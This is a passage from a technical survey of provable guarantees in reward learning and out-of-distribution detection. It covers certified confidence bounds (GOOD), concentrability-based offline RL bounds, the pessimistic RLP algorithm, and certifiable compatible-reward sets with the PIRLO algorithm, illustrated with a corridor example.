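These theorems assume that the learner has no outliers to train on. Sampled negatives provide some, and *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) proves that a more diverse set of outliers gives an error bound that is no larger. Any detector that does well on the wider set also does well on the narrower set it contains, so widening the set can only rule detectors out, and the worst one left can't be worse than before. Adding model rollouts to perturbed demonstrations should help for the same reason, as long as the rollouts are bad behaviour.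 The theorem doesn't establish how much the bound shrinks, and the reduction may be zero.

### Certified boxes around negatives

Bitterwolf and colleagues obtained guarantees for the area immediately around each outlier. Their training method, GOOD, computes an upper bound on the classifier's confidence within a small box around an outlier and lowers this bound instead of the confidence at the outlier itself.

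The limit comes from interval bound propagation, which follows a range of values through the network. Suppose a unit computes $2a-3b$, with $a$ between 0.9 and 1.1 and $b$ between 0.4 and 0.6. Its largest value, from the largest $a$ and the smallest $b$, is $2.2-1.2=1$, and its smallest is $1.8-1.8=0$. The range from 0 to 1 is then passed to the next layer. The final range may be wider than the network's true range of outputs, because it allows combinations of values that no single input produces, but the output at any point in the box cannot exceed its upper end.

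The table shows how often a normal image received higher confidence than an outlier. The guaranteed figure uses the certified upper limit on each outlier's confidence, so no attack within the box can lower the result below that figure. CIFAR-100 contains photographs in 100 other categories, and SVHN is the set of house numbers.

| Normal images and outliers | Training | Unaltered outliers (%) | Attacked outliers (%) | Guaranteed (%) |
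|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 92.4 | 11.0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | GOOD, boxes around 80% of outliers | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | GOOD, boxes around all outliers | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |
| SVHN and CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 100.0 | 62.5 | 0 |
| SVHN and CIFAR-10 | GOOD, boxes around all outliers | 99.7 | 98.4 | 98.1 |

The guarantee barely hurt performance when the normal images were house numbers, but it hurt performance a lot with CIFAR-10, apparently because of false negatives. The 50 million training outliers included pictures from CIFAR-10's own categories, and lowering confidence throughout a box around a picture of a dog also lowers it for the dogs in CIFAR-10. Bitterwolf and colleagues reduced the damage by certifying only the 80% of outliers in each batch with the lowest certified loss and treating the rest as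 ordinary outliers. A later method, *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021), also certifies a limit on confidence around each outlier while keeping high accuracy on normal images.

Average performance carried over to new kinds of outlier better than the guarantee did. A GOOD classifier of handwritten digits that was never trained on letters gave a random digit higher confidence than a random letter 99.0% of the time. The guaranteed figure for letters was only 3.3% when each pixel could change by up to 30% of its range.

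One could train a reward network with the same technique. The loss would push down the upper limit of the reward in a box around each negative, and the user could check afterwards which boxes have a limit below zero. Unlike the Lipschitz argument, this needs no single constant for the whole network, so the reward could change quickly near the kerb and slowly elsewhere. But it would certify only the boxes, which in 17 dimensions would still fill a negligible part of the space.

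A guarantee far from the data has to come from the form of the model. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) presents a classifier whose confidence provably falls towards a uniform guess far from the training data. Bitterwolf and colleagues write that the method builds estimates of the normal and outlier densities into the classifier's confidence, but gives no meaningful guarantee around inputs close to the normal data. A reward model built this way would be safe far from the data but could still be wrong just off the expert's path.

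### Guarantees along the optimiser's path

A learner could instead aim to protect only the points that a particular optimiser reaches. For example, the guarantee for conservative objective models covers the average design found by gradient ascent, and PET's guarantee covers best-of-$n$ sampling. Neither has to cover all $10^{17}$ cubes, because the search visits only a few of them.

IRL assumes that the expert's behaviour is close to the best available, so the expert's return can serve as a check on the learned reward. After training, one can freeze the reward, run the optimiser again and compare the return it finds with the expert's. A much higher return points to an error in the reward, unless the expert was worse than assumed. If many runs find nothing better, that optimiser probably can't exploit the reward with that computing budget in that environment.

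This evidence is only as good as the search. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that an attack can fail even when high-confidence points are nearby. Around an outlier, all the units in a layer may output zero, so the gradient is zero and gives the search no direction. They ran their attack from several starting points and tried altered images found by attacking other models, without which they would have greatly overestimated the safety of some classifiers. If a reward network has learned to be flat around its negatives, a gradient-based optimiser could miss errors in the same way, and a later user with a different search method might find them.

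### Concentrability

A guarantee about the resulting policy can tolerate errors in the reward as long as they don't lead the policy astray. The theorem for VINS and the return bound for *CLARE* take this form. More general theorems need a measure of how well the data cover a policy, and the usual one is the concentrability coefficient,

$$C_\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{\rho^{\pi}(s,a)}{d(s,a)},$$

where $d$ gives the frequencies in the data. This is the ratio $C$ from the first example, with the log in place of the sampler. If a policy spends 20% of its time at a pair that makes up 1% of the log, $C_\pi$ is at least 20.

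Jiang and Xie use it to bound the error in a policy's estimated return when the log contains rewards:

$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\lesssim\;\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of logged transitions, $V_{\max}$ the largest possible return, $|\mathcal F|$ the number of value functions the learner considers, and $\delta$ the probability that the bound fails. The symbol $\lesssim$ omits a constant. A policy with five times the coefficient needs five times the data for the same accuracy. The bound also assumes that applying the Bellman equation to any function in $\mathcal F$ gives another function in $\mathcal F$. Enlarging the network can break this assumption.

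Known structure can make up for missing data. Jiang and Xie show that if the value functions are weighted sums of fixed features, the data only need to cover the combinations of features that the policy encounters, even if $C_\pi$ is infinite. For example, if we knew that the corridor's reward was a linear function of position, its values at cells 3 and 6 would determine its value at cell 0. But the corridor's reward isn't linear, because it is 1 in cell 6 and 0 in the three cells before it.

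Older theory often required a bounded coefficient for every policy, which in a large space is nearly as demanding as covering the whole space. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, require a bounded coefficient only for an optimal policy, or another good policy chosen for comparison. They write this coefficient as $C^*$, and $C^*=1$ means that the data come entirely from that policy.

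Covering one good policy is enough if the learner is pessimistic, because pessimism stops it from preferring poorly covered alternatives. For ordinary offline reinforcement learning with $N$ samples, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the shortfall in return shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ when the data come almost entirely from an expert, and to $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ when the data are more mixed.

Imitation can beat pessimism when most of the data come from an expert and the learner knows this. Suppose a problem has a single state and the best action makes up more than half the log. The expected loss from choosing the most common action then falls exponentially with $N$, much faster than the pessimistic method guarantees.

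### Reward Learning with Pessimism

Zhao and colleagues apply this theory to IRL in an algorithm called Reward Learning with Pessimism (RLP), which uses no negatives. It is for tasks of a fixed length $H$ with $S$ states and $A$ actions. It learns from $K$ logged episodes in which, for every state visited, the expert has either supplied an action or said whether they might take the logged one. Ordinary demonstrations are the special case in which the expert also generated the log.

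RLP starts from the formula that generates every compatible reward from a function of state $V$ and a penalty $A_h(s,a)$ for actions the expert avoids. It replaces the true transition probabilities and expert policy with estimates from the log, then subtracts a second penalty for uncertainty:

$$b_h(s,a)=c\,\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{\ell\,\hat v}{n}}+\frac{H\ell}{n}+\frac{\epsilon}{H}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{\ell}{n}}\right),\;H\right\}.$$

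In this formula, $n$ is the number of times the log contains the pair at step $h$, or 1 if it never does. The term $\hat v$ is the estimated variance of $V$ at the next state, $\epsilon$ is the target accuracy, $c$ is a constant, and $\ell$ is a logarithmic factor that grows with the number of rewards RLP has to estimate at once. A hundred times as much data makes the first term ten times smaller if the next state is random. The first term disappears when the next state is certain, because $\hat v$ is then zero.

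A pair that never occurs in the log gets the largest penalty, $cH$, which is comparable to the maximum total reward of an episode. This treats every unlogged pair as a negative without any sampling. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes pessimistic value iteration, which subtracts a similar penalty at each value update. RLP puts the penalty into the reward itself, so anyone who later uses the reward also gets the penalty.

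If $V=0$ and avoided actions carry a penalty of 1, the reward in the corridor is close to zero along the demonstrated path and very low everywhere else. An agent that starts in cell 1 walks right because that is the quickest way back to logged behaviour. Cell 0 could be left with a mistaken reward of 2 if no sampled negatives landed there, but this cannot happen with RLP.

With high probability, RLP's reward never exceeds the true one, and it gives nearly the true value to any policy that the log covers well. These are the two conditions that make a learned reward safe for planning. RLP measures coverage by an average instead of a maximum:

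$$\frac{1}{HS}\sum_{h}\sum_{s,a}\frac{\rho_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{\rho_h^{b}(s,a)}\le C^*,$$

where $\rho^b$ gives the log's frequencies at each step. Apart from constants, logarithms and a term that matters less as $\epsilon$ shrinks, the number of episodes it needs is

$$K\approx\frac{H^4\,S\,C^*\log\mathcal N}{\epsilon^2}.$$

The term $\log\mathcal N$ measures the variety of candidate rewards and is at most about $S$. When the evaluated policy is the expert's own and rewards are bounded by 1, $H^4$ improves to $H^3$.

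Zhao and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, every algorithm needs at least on the order of $H^2SC^*\min(S,A)/\epsilon^2$ episodes to estimate all the compatible rewards. If there are at least as many actions as states, RLP is therefore within a factor of about $H^2$ of the best possible.

Worst-case bounds can call for far more data than a simple problem needs. For a 10-step task in the corridor with an error of at most 1 in the return, the improved bound, including its smaller term, gives about 14,000 demonstrations. But all demonstrations in the corridor are identical, so one contains as much information as 14,000. The theory also covers only tabular problems. In a continuous space, the log almost never contains the same pair twice, so the counts in the penalty are nearly all 0 or 1.

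The guarantee that the estimate "never exceeds the true reward" also applies only when RLP's estimate and the true formula use the same choice of $V$ and $A_h(s,a)$. This choice fixes the scale and offset of the reward, but someone has to make it outside the algorithm, and no one can tell from the log which choice reflects what the expert wanted.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives a bound that also applies outside the tabular setting. The method estimates the expert's policy by classification and a Q-function by regression, and the error in the recovered reward is at most the regression error plus a multiple of the classification error. The multiple depends on $1/(1-\gamma)$ and on coverage coefficients similar to concentrability. But the bound covers only the reward's average error over logged behaviour. A policy that departs from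 that behaviour can still reach state-action pairs where the error is large, just as a policy could reach the high-scoring tenth of the negatives.

### Which rewards the data can certify

Lazzati and colleagues ask which rewards one can prove compatible with the expert from a dataset. They criticise Zhao and colleagues' definition of compatibility because it requires the expert's policy to be optimal in every state, including those the expert never reaches. Their own definition requires the policy to be optimal only from the task's starting states.

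To allow for transitions outside the log, they consider every transition model $p'$ that agrees with the true one on all the pairs the logging policy can visit. With $\mathcal R_{p'}$ for the set of rewards that make the expert optimal under $p'$, they define

$$\mathcal R^{\cap}=\bigcap_{p'}\mathcal R_{p'},\qquad \mathcal R^{\cup}=\bigcup_{p'}\mathcal R_{p'}.$$

Every reward in $\mathcal R^{\cap}$ is compatible with the expert, and every reward outside $\mathcal R^{\cup}$ is incompatible, however the unlogged part of the environment works. Lazzati and colleagues prove that these two sets are the tightest bounds on the true set of compatible rewards that can be learned from the data.

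In the corridor, the expert's demonstrations alone can neither certify nor reject the usual family of rewards, with $x$ in cell 0. As before, they can't reject $x=2$. They also can't certify $x=0$, because they don't rule out that a left step from cell 3 leads straight to cell 6, which would earn 9 instead of the expert's 7.29.

More data can settle the matter without covering the whole corridor, provided that no route through the unlogged part could earn more than the expert's. Suppose the log also shows where both actions lead in cells 2 to 6. Any undiscovered shortcut now has to start in cell 0 or 1, so the fastest possible route using one goes from cell 3 to 2, to 1 and then to 6. It takes three steps and earns 7.29, the same as the expert's walk. Every $x$ up to 1 is now certain to be compatible, although the log contains nothing about the actions in cells 0 and 1. A value of 2 remains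 undecided because a wall could still block the way to cell 0.

Demonstrations alone certify very little. Lazzati and colleagues prove that if the log contains only the expert's actions, every reward function in $\mathcal R^{\cap}$ assigns the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in the same state. Suppose a surgeon's records contain only operations. No certified reward function can then assign waiting a higher immediate reward than operating, even though an operation hurts now and its benefits come later. The certified reward functions mostly restate the expert's choices, which brings IRL close to behavioural cloning. Once the log includes where an alternative action leads, and the expert's action leads somewhere else, some certified reward functions can assign the alternative more immediate reward.

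The PIRLO algorithm estimates the inner and outer sets from a finite log. It keeps a reward in the inner set only if the reward is compatible under every transition model that is statistically plausible given the data, and removes one from the outer set only if it is incompatible under all of those models. With high probability, the true set of compatible rewards then lies between the two estimates. This guarantee adds a term proportional to $H^6/(\rho_{\min}\epsilon^2)$ to the amount of data required, where $\rho_{\min}$ is the lowest probability with which the logging policy visits any pair on the expert's path.

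PIRLO can also check a reward that another method has learned, and Lazzati and colleagues tried this with highway driving data. The check classifies the reward as compatible, incompatible or undecided. It could be applied to a reward trained on negatives, but only in a finite problem where the expert always takes the same action in a given state at a given step. Its running time grows slightly faster than $HS^2A$, so dividing HalfCheetah's observations into cubes with sides of 0.1 would again make it infeasible.
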